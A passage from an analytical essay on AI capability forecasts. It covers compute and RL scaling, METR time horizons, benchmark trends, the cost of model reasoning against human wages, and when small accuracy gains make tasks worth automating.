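Halving compute growth therefore halves time-horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues use 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, which gives a multiplier of about 0.89.

The exponent γ also measures how much the time horizon grows with training compute when the algorithms stay the same. With γ at 0.454, ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but use much the same methods. One slope fitted both families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude, although the curve levelled off somewhat at the top.

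For future compute, the forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projection, which continues the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. Under this projection, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than the trend suggests. This delay is longer because models reach the harder milestone later, so more of the growth they need falls in the slow period. The forecast excludes the possibility that AI researchers avoid the delay by improving algorithms so quickly that compute no longer limits them.

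Nobody can test these delays before the slowdown in compute begins. But the assumption of steady growth already looks doubtful, because Epoch AI found that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. According to the organisation Globaia, METR's measurements reached about 17 hours in April 2026, although METR considers anything above 16 hours less reliable. Even if the horizon then doubled only every seven months, it would reach a working month of 167 hours in early 2028, earlier than the 2029 date Whitfill and colleagues give for growth without a slowdown.

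### Scores since the forecasts

When You wrote, models solved almost none of the problems in two benchmarks that are now nearly solved. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, o3 scored 3%, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). On Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, the best score at launch was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The later scores come from OpenAI, Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), and the ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

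| Model and release | ARC-AGI-2 | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 models | 3% (o3) | About 5% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 85.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 92.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 95.8% | – |

Epoch AI revised Tier 4 between the first score and the later ones, but the revision can't explain a rise this large. The small recent gains on ARC-AGI-2 don't show a slowdown, since so few points are left to gain.

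The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better check because it combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can still measure progress after models max out a single test. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have improved on this scale at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that progress sped up from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024. This was five months before o1, so reasoning models may not fully explain the speedup.

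Published scores have kept rising at about the same rate since the forecasts. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the record rose from 136.6 to 150.0, or 14.8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose to 162.5, or 14.9 points a year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September; the trend line's value for its release date is 165.3. Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores as results come in, which can change a model's score by a point or two, but a slowdown to a fifth of the earlier rate, or even to half, would be obvious.

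The index measures performance on benchmarks, and models may have improved more slowly at other kinds of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### New base models

In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a forthcoming model code-named Spud as "a new base" and "a new pretrain", the result of perhaps two years of research (Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). That model was presumably GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April.

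OpenAI then built GPT-6 Astra with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports plans for 400,000 next. We can't tell from these counts how long the run lasted or how much of it was pretraining. But OpenAI partly credits pretraining for the improvement, so Astra's scores don't isolate the effect of RL on an unchanged base.

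Other evidence suggests that the network itself became more capable. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on tasks that it had to answer without a chain of thought. The task length at which Astra succeeds half the time is between 8 minutes and an hour of human work, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks. An earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A stronger base model would produce this result, though later training can also improve performance without a chain of thought.

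The evidence here goes against Ord's prediction about tokens. OpenAI reports that on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used substantially fewer output tokens. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's models also have most of the highest scores for a given number of output tokens. Ord assumed that pretraining had stalled, but with a new base model, OpenAI could get higher scores without longer reasoning.

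His claim about the cost of RL may still be right, since a company that follows a cheap tenfold increase with its largest training run ever is no longer getting its gains almost for free. You's forecast about compute may also be right. RL compute may well have caught up with total training compute in 2026 and slowed to fourfold growth a year, but laboratories don't publish the figures needed to check this. The slowdown in capabilities that both men thought might follow had clearly not appeared by late 2026.

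New base models have not pushed scores clearly above the trend either. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.2 points higher on Epoch's index than GPT-5.4 Pro had seven weeks earlier, while the trend alone would have added 1.9. That 1.3-point difference is well within the margin of error. GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman called a "generational leap", scored almost exactly on the trend line, and its gains were uneven. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol by almost 15 points on FrontierMath, but on a version of Artificial Analysis's broad index it scored 61.2 to Sol's 60.9.

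The steady line has two plausible explanations, and the scores of finished commercial models fit both. The gains from RL on the old base models may have been running out, with new pretraining arriving in time to replace them. Or RL could still have improved the old bases a lot, and progress would have continued without a new one.

### Google's account of its progress

Google DeepMind's explanations of its own progress raise the same difficulty. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and Google saw no significant speed-up in progress as a result. Gemini 4 Argon was above the trend, which Google credited to more compute and more investment by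 the organisation. Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index, which brought Google closer to the leading models than at any time since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

A month later, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, according to Globaia, but acknowledged that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. But in September, Jean-Stanislas Denain, who had earlier criticised Ord's estimate for RL, told Lambert (2026) in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* that the figures laboratories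 had published were not very strong evidence of imminent, self-sustaining acceleration.

AI assistance could raise the returns to RL on an existing base model by producing better training problems and algorithms, but it could just as well help to pretrain a stronger base model. Google doesn't separate these effects in its explanations, and it could have used its extra compute for either RL or pretraining.

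### DeepSeek against the frontier

DeepSeek worked from V3-Base throughout 2025, with some further pretraining, so its models give a rough idea of how reasoning models progress without a much stronger base. The table compares their scores on Epoch's index with the trend line for the best reasoning models on the same dates.

| DeepSeek model | Release | Score | Frontier trend | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
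| V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 141.4 | 8 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.3 | 3 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 142.0 | 147.3 | 5 |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 145.0 | 152.1 | 7 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 154.6 | 8 |

DeepSeek's first round of reasoning training added 6.6 points. The next ten months of work on much the same base added 6.8, a rate of about 8 points a year, while the frontier rose by 14 points a year. By the end of the year, DeepSeek was as far behind the frontier as it had been before R1. The forecasters expected this pattern from a base that hardly changes, but it is far from proof that they were right. DeepSeek also had much less compute than its American rivals for RL and for experiments, and either shortage could have held it back.

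The next-generation model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 149.2 in April 2026, only 2.8 points above V3.2. A version released in August scored 155.2. If the August version kept the same base model, as its name suggests, later training added 6 points in less than four months, faster than the frontier improved over the same period.

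## What does the extra thinking cost compared with human work?

Epoch's index measures how well models perform, but not what each answer costs. If a higher score comes from longer thinking, users pay for the extra thinking on every task.

The cost of training, by contrast, is spread over all later use. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on extra training. That adds 10 cents to the cost of each task if the model performs 10 billion tasks, and 1 cent if it performs 100 billion. If the company instead gets the same improvement from longer thinking that adds a dollar to the cost of each task, the added cost stays at a dollar per task however many customers it has. Ord writes in *The Scaling Series* that these costs "can't be made up in volume".

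### Ord's hourly costs

In December 2025, Ord asked whether AI agents were becoming more expensive relative to human workers. METR's time horizons had grown exponentially for seven years, but over the same period models had grown about 4,000-fold in parameters and about 100,000-fold in tokens per task. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, defines an agent's hourly cost as

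hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon / length of that horizon

The horizon is measured in human working time, so dividing an agent's cost by its horizon gives an hourly cost that can be compared with a wage. If task length and cost both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If cost grows faster than task length, the newest agents can do longer tasks but compete less well with people on price.

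METR could not simply give Ord the cost of its tests, because it runs each model until performance has clearly stopped improving and sometimes spends many times more than necessary. Ord instead used a METR chart that plots several models' time horizons against spending on tokens, with both axes logarithmic. Human work appears as a nearly straight line, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise and then flatten.

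Ord marks a "sweet spot" on each curve, where the hourly cost is lowest, and a "saturation point", where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Diminishing returns begin before the sweet spot, not at it as he says, because by then the return on an extra dollar has fallen to the average return on all the dollars spent so far.

| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per human hour of work |
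|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Software engineer | Any length | $120 at best |

By these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. At its full horizon, where it fails half the time, o3 costs $525 for work that an engineer would do for $180.

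Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use to fall further behind METR's trend. But the chart includes few models, and the trend depends heavily on o3 and GPT-5. METR based its price estimates for those two on o1, an expensive model, so Ord suspects their true costs were several times lower. Some curves also jump at the end because the model gave no answer until its budget had almost run out, so an apparent plateau may include useful work.

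### Greenblatt's reply

Denain's reply to Ord for Epoch AI cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that it matters how an AI's cost compares with the cost of having people do the same task. Greenblatt says a model's cost per task might rise because the model is doing larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, or because it is using more compute relative to what a person would cost. Only the second makes AI less competitive with people.

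Greenblatt plots the longest task a model can do on each budget. For short tasks, he expects the model's cost to grow in proportion to task length, as a person's does. Beyond some length, each further increase in task length takes a disproportionate increase in compute. A more capable model does tasks of any given length at lower cost, and its costs stay proportional up to longer tasks. The graphs use invented data, so they explain the argument but aren't evidence for it.

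Suppose an engineer charges $100 an hour, and a model costs 3% as much for tasks of up to eight hours. Suppose also that beyond eight hours, each doubling of task length takes eight times as much compute, a rate Greenblatt mentions as possible for work that is easy to check.

| Task length | Engineer | Model | Model's cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $3 | 3% |
| 8 hours | $800 | $24 | 3% |
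| 16 hours | $1,600 | $192 | 12% |
| 32 hours | $3,200 | $1,536 | 48% |
| 64 hours | $6,400 | $12,288 | 192% |

The model and the engineer each cost eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, so the model's cost stays at 3% of the engineer's. Beyond eight hours, each doubling of task length quadruples the model's cost relative to the engineer's. If a new model kept the cost at 3% for tasks of up to 32 hours, a 32-hour task would cost $96 instead of $1,536. That is four times the $24 cost of an eight-hour task, but only because the task is four times as long.

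Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for task length. Dividing it by the engineer's $120 hourly rate gives Greenblatt's fraction, which is 11% for GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks and 292% for o3 at its full horizon. So Ord and Greenblatt largely agree on what to measure but disagree about how it has changed. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from doing longer tasks at the same low fraction of human cost. But he thinks some progress, probably including the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, depended on spending a larger fraction.

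AISI found that token use in successful runs grows roughly in line with task length, which fits the proportional range. That range may be shorter in ordinary jobs than on benchmarks. An engineer who knows a project can rule out most bad approaches immediately, while a model without that knowledge may use more and more tokens on them as the task grows.

### What METR's runs cost

One analysis used METR's public data to compare the cost of the tokens in each run with the cost of a person doing the same task. For each model, it used successful runs on tasks close in length to the model's 50% time horizon. Recent frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person, and this fraction did not rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Including failed runs raised the fraction for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which used many tokens even when they failed, but changed it little for most other models.

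The same analysis then limited how much a model could spend on each task. It calculated the longest task for which

P(success) × P(cost is under the limit, given success) ≥ 50%

With no limit on spending, this horizon doubled about every three months after 2024. With spending limited to a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of human cost, it still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. If progress had mostly come from spending a growing fraction of human cost, the tightest limit should have slowed it sharply.

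These costs are much lower than Ord's because he divides the maximum budget per task by the time horizon that the model reaches with that budget. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, and a larger budget raises it partly by letting the model finish much longer tasks. For GPT-5, his method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of about 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method the model needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across the models, his method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times higher than the median cost of successful runs.

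This is a strong objection to Ord's estimates of the absolute cost, and because the error varies so much between models, it also makes his trend unreliable. But 3% is probably too low for a typical buyer. At any given length, models are more likely to succeed on the cheaper tasks, and the estimate assumes an equal split between input and output tokens, which have different prices. The estimate also leaves out the cost of checking the work, and a model's success rate matters as well as its price in deciding whether it is worth using.

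### How quickly a fixed score gets cheaper

Denain also objects that Ord looked only at models that were state of the art when they came out, and so missed how much cheaper the same performance later becomes. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used around 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed only about 5 million to match that score. That is about nine times fewer tokens, but each one cost more, so the dollar cost fell by a factor of about three. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about five in a full year.

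Costs fall because developers can train a smaller model on a larger one's reasoning, teach a model to reason more concisely, or run it on better hardware and software. Denain estimated that costs fall overall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found the same range for the cost of reaching a given benchmark score in *The Price of Progress*. They attribute a fall of about a factor of three a year to better algorithms.

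Epoch AI followed this up in September 2026 with a larger study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, including GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and chess puzzles. For each date and score, it finds the cheapest way to reach that score with any available model, reasoning setting and token budget. This measures the cost per answer rather than per token, which matters because a model with cheaper tokens may need many more of them.

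Since 2023, the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives separate rates for different benchmarks and for scores of different ages.

| | Fall per quarter | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 47% | 13 |
| Games and puzzles | 39–43% | 7–10 |
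| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 |
| A score that a model has just reached | 66% | 75 |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7 |

In their most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. They call the earlier model o3 but give the release date of the smaller o3-mini. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of a given FrontierMath score changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

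### From $50,000 to $296

Denain imagines a model that can build the web interface for a complex economic model, but only with $50,000 of compute. Suppose a person would do the same job for $2,000. The time until the model matches that price is

t = ln(C / H) / ln(r)

C is the model's cost today, H is the human cost, and r is how many times cheaper the model's work becomes each year.

| Times cheaper per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach $2,000 |
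|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | $3,846 | $296 | $23 | 15 months |
| 10 | $5,000 | $500 | $50 | 17 months |
| 5 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $400 | 24 months |

A task that AI has only just become able to do might get cheaper more quickly at first. If the annual cost reduction slows smoothly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, the task would cost about $1,300 after one year and $140 after two.

Even if Ord's hourly costs were right, the same formula suggests they would delay parity with human wages by less than a year. If prices fell 13-fold a year, o3's $350 an hour would drop to the engineer's $120 in about five months, and if they fell fivefold, it would take about eight months. The delay would become serious only if each new generation cost a larger multiple of human wages than the last, as Ord fears.

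### Cheaper models or cheaper use of the same model?

Other price indices fall much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%) from January 2025 to July 2026, but not at all in the last six months of that period. At a 40% annual decline, the job in Denain's example would still cost $18,000 after two years if it kept using the same number of tokens.

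Zhu looks at list prices across the whole market, while Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that can reach each score and counts savings from using fewer tokens. A buyer who switches models promptly should therefore see costs fall faster than Zhu's list prices. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price per completed task, but had task data for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, which Zhu acknowledges is too few to test Epoch's result.

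Zhu found that individual models' prices fell by only about 7% a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a similar contrast. The price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year, but the prices of models that stayed on sale fell by only 14%, or rose by about 11% when weighted by use. Most of the savings therefore come from switching to a new model, not from lower prices for the same one. The new model may have a better base, better post-training or both, and the price data can't separate these effects.

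Thinking sometimes gets cheaper even when the model stays the same. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and credited more efficient systems. Users could then buy five times as much thinking for the same money.

### Cheap scores and hard tasks

Benchmarks may exaggerate how fast useful work is getting cheaper. Denain warns that small models trained on larger models' outputs do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. He also expects that models below some minimum size can't be strong general agents, however they are trained.

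Models may also have seen some test questions in training. Zhu found signs of this in six of the benchmarks used to place older and newer models on one capability scale. Removing those benchmarks barely changed the models' ranking, but the estimated price then fell considerably more slowly under two of three statistical methods. So a test can rank models correctly and still exaggerate how much better the new ones are.

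Real work also has costs that a cheaper model doesn't remove. If a task takes $10 of compute and $50 of a person's time to check the result, making the compute 13 times cheaper cuts the total only from $60 to about $51. Investors may also be partly subsidizing prices, since AI companies can sell below cost while they compete for customers.

Falling prices also don't raise the highest score a given model can reach. If the price falls to a thirteenth, a user can buy 13 times as many tokens for the same money, but a model that has already levelled off at 60% would still score 60%. The lower price would only reduce the user's bill.

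## How can a small gain in score make a task worth automating?

When a model's score has almost levelled off, longer thinking may add only a point or two, but that can be enough to make the model useful for a job it couldn't do before. On long tasks, a slightly lower error rate at each step can double the length of task a model completes. Where mistakes are expensive, automation is worthwhile only above a certain success rate, and a small gain may raise the model above that rate. If someone can check the answers, even a model that rarely succeeds may be worth running.

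### Errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability pⁿ, so the longest task it completes at a success rate of s has about this many steps:

H = ln s / ln p

With s at 50%, a model that gets 98% of steps right can complete a task of about 34 steps, and one that gets 99% right can complete about 69. The extra point doubles the length because it halves the error rate. A weaker model gains much less from one point, since going from 80% to 81% per step lengthens the task only from 3.1 steps to 3.3.

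*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. In the earlier example, a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5% as it uses ten times more tokens each time. If those are accuracies per step, the model has a 50% chance of completing tasks of 3.1, 6.6, 13.5 and 27.4 steps, respectively. The gains in accuracy keep shrinking, but the length of task the model can complete at that success rate roughly doubles each time.

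The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake is the same at every step and that the model never corrects one. To test whether the error rate stays constant, the researchers gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number. At every turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Without thinking, nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% success rate within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that drop would have taken 69 turns.

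Longer histories made the models less accurate, and so did the models' own earlier mistakes. The researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with made-up ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models performed well with a long, error-free history, but they also got worse when it contained mistakes.

This effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. RL may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of continuing the text in the same way. Or they may have handled each turn independently because the history no longer included their earlier chains of thought.

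In a test of how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one mistake in about 9,800 steps and Gemini one in about 540. Their accuracies per step would differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, yet GPT-5 could handle a sum 18 times as long.

Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and real tasks often let a model go back and fix a mistake. If a model with 98% accuracy per step catches and fixes four out of five of its mistakes, only 0.4% of steps end in a lasting error. The length of task it can complete half the time rises from 34 steps to about 173. Extra thinking spent on checking can therefore let a model complete much longer tasks, provided it can recognise its mistakes.

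A step can also be harder when it is part of a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, asked Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, to calculate a chain of values, each depending on the one before. The model got the first 24 values right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, but in only 72% when the same 24 values were the start of a 48-value task. In a later experiment that still asked for 24 values, adding 144 tokens to the lists of numbers in the prompt lowered accuracy by 11.5 points. The formula can therefore overestimate a model's success on long tasks when it uses the model's accuracy on short ones.

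### The half-life of an AI agent

Most real tasks don't come as a countable list of equal steps, but they do take people a measurable amount of time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work that a task requires. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

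where h is METR's 50% time horizon. Like a radioactive atom, the agent has a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord's model predicts that the horizon at 80% reliability is about a third as long as the horizon at 50%. At 90% it is a seventh as long, and at 99% about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, compared with the 19 minutes the model predicts at 80%.

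In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains, a more flexible curve fits METR's data better:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the constant-rate model. When k is below 1, the risk of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. The best estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Compared with the constant-rate model, this curve gives agents higher success rates on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and lower rates on shorter ones. The lower rates on shorter tasks matter for automation because a business usually needs a success rate well above 50%.

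According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, had reached a 50% horizon of about a work week by November 2026. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the two curves give the following lengths.

| Success rate needed | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
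| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

An agent that can do a week's work half the time may therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of a few minutes. Ord calls horizons at the 99% level "deeply uncertain". A third curve, which METR uses, fits slightly better than Ord's second curve but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Even the 80% horizon isn't a fully separate measurement, because METR's curve has only two parameters. METR (2026) acknowledges that better results on very long tasks can therefore lower a model's estimated 80% horizon.

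The falling failure rate may also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of all tasks and 1 hour on the rest. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds 93% of the time on the easy kind and 50% on the hard kind, or 72% on average. If every task had the same constant failure rate, matching that 72% average, the agent would succeed on only 4% of ten-hour tasks. Instead it succeeds on 25%, nearly all of them easy. The risk seems to fall with time, although it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that a horizon curve like METR's can't rule out this explanation, or even the possibility that risk rises during each task. A company that wants to automate one kind of work should therefore measure the agent on that work rather than rely on the average curve.

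The horizons are more uncertain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make a horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always reflect the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

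### The break-even success rate

Whether an employer should use an agent depends on what its failures cost. Let W be the cost of having a person do the task, a the cost of one attempt by the agent, and E the cost of an error that nobody catches in time. Assume for now that the person makes no errors. Automation is cheaper when

a + (1 − p) · E < W

which means that the success rate p must be above

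1 − (W − a) / E

If the person costs $100, an attempt $5 and an error $1,000, the agent has to succeed more than 90.5% of the time to be cheaper. At 89%, each task costs $115 on average, $110 of it from errors, so the employer should keep the person. At 92%, the average falls to $85, so a gain of only three points on a benchmark can make the task worth automating.

Longer thinking can make the task not worth automating again. If the extra tokens raise the cost of an attempt to $50, the break-even success rate rises to 95%, and an agent that still succeeds 92% of the time costs $130 per task. Longer thinking may also improve the success rate. At 95.5%, the agent costs $95 per task, which is less than the person but still more than the agent that spends $5 per attempt and succeeds 92% of the time. The extra $45 pays for itself only if it prevents at least 4.5 errors per hundred tasks, which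 means raising the success rate from 92% to at least 96.5%.

Falling prices will make long thinking more affordable, but even a free attempt would need a 90% success rate in this example. Human mistakes reduce the success rate the agent needs. If the person also gets 3% of tasks wrong, the true cost of human work is $130, and an agent that costs $5 per attempt has to succeed only 87.5% of the time.

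The break-even rate varies greatly with the cost of an error.

| Cost of an error | Break-even rate, $5 attempt | Break-even rate, $50 attempt |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 52.5% | 75% |
| $500 | 81% | 90% |
| $1,000 | 90.5% | 95% |
| $5,000 | 98.1% | 99% |
| $20,000 | 99.5% | 99.75% |

Going from 89% to 92% changes the decision in only one row of each column. This is why sudden changes for individual tasks can add up to a gradual change for a whole economy. If a company has 1,000 kinds of task with break-even rates spread evenly between 50% and 100%, raising an agent's success rate on all of them from 89% to 92% makes 60 more worth automating. The next three points add another 60. In practice the agent will also be better at some tasks than others, which spreads the changes out further. A small gain would have a large, sudden effect only if many tasks had nearly the same threshold, for instance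 because a regulator set one standard for all of them.

The savings also start small. The company in the first example saves nothing at the 90.5% threshold and $15 per task at 92%. Most of the benefit comes once the agent is well past the threshold.

Because errors compound across steps, a tiny improvement in per-step accuracy can move an agent past these thresholds. On a 34-step task, an agent that gets 99.7% of steps right succeeds 90.3% of the time, just below the break-even rate. Raising its per-step accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, to 99.75%, increases its success rate to 91.8%, just above break-even.

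Time horizons give an estimate of how soon a task might become worth automating. With a constant failure rate and a 40-hour horizon, an agent succeeds on 87% of eight-hour tasks. Doubling the horizon raises that to 93%, which is enough to make them worth automating. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports, this takes less than four months. If k is 0.6 instead, the agent starts at 77% and needs three doublings, or about 11 months. Different assumptions about failures can therefore change a forecast of automation by more than half a year, even for the same horizon.

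### When one success is enough

The break-even rate is high in these examples because a wrong answer does damage before anyone notices. If a reliable check rejects wrong answers, a failure costs only the attempt and the check. With V for the value of a correct answer and c for the cost of checking, an attempt is worth making when

p · V > a + c

If a discovery is worth $10 million and each attempt costs $100,000, including checking the result, the attempts are profitable on average when more than 1% succeed. Raising the success rate from 0.5% to 2% would therefore turn an expected loss into an expected profit. Small gains can matter for checked work even when the model almost always fails, whereas for unchecked work they matter most when the model is already close to perfect.

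Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one such result. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Finding it took 60 hours of work and cost about $100,000. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard. Its designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after the announcement (The Hacker News, 2026). No production system was affected.

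A price of $100,000 is low for finding a weakness before anyone relied on the standard, which might have protected communications for decades. But that price covers only one success, and the average cost per discovery would also include attempts on other schemes that found nothing. Experts also had to check the attack, though reviewing a specific attack takes far less work than searching for one.

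Mathematics has even better checks. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, from July 2026, describes a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable as extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof, was ready the next day. People can use a proof that has passed the check without knowing how often the models fail at such problems.

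Checks can also stop errors from compounding within a task. *Agent economics*, a forum post that applies Ord's half-life to the cost of agents, considers an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task and so only about a 6% chance of completing a four-hour one. At eight hours, the chance is one in 256. If each hour of the agent's work costs $5, repeating the whole eight-hour task until it succeeds costs $10,240 on average. If someone can check each hour's work and have the agent redo only the part that failed, each hour takes two attempts on average, and the total is $80 plus the cost of the checks. A person at $100 an hour would charge $800. Whether the agent is worth using therefore depends on whether the work can be divided and checked.

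This only works if checking an answer is much cheaper than doing the task. If it costs $500 of an expert's time to judge each answer and one answer in a thousand is right, checking alone costs about $500,000 per right answer.

### More reasoning in stock trading

Trading has no such check. Traders learn whether a decision was good only after committing money, and luck affects the result. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested whether more reasoning helps in these conditions. For each of three inexpensive models (DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), they changed only the reasoning level.

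On each of 241 trading days in 2024, a model scored 100 large US stocks. A simulated fund bought the ten with the highest scores, bet against the ten with the lowest, held each position for five days and paid 0.1% in costs whenever it bought or sold. Three models were each tested with price data, news that named the companies, and news with the names removed, which gave nine comparisons between low reasoning and the lowest level available.

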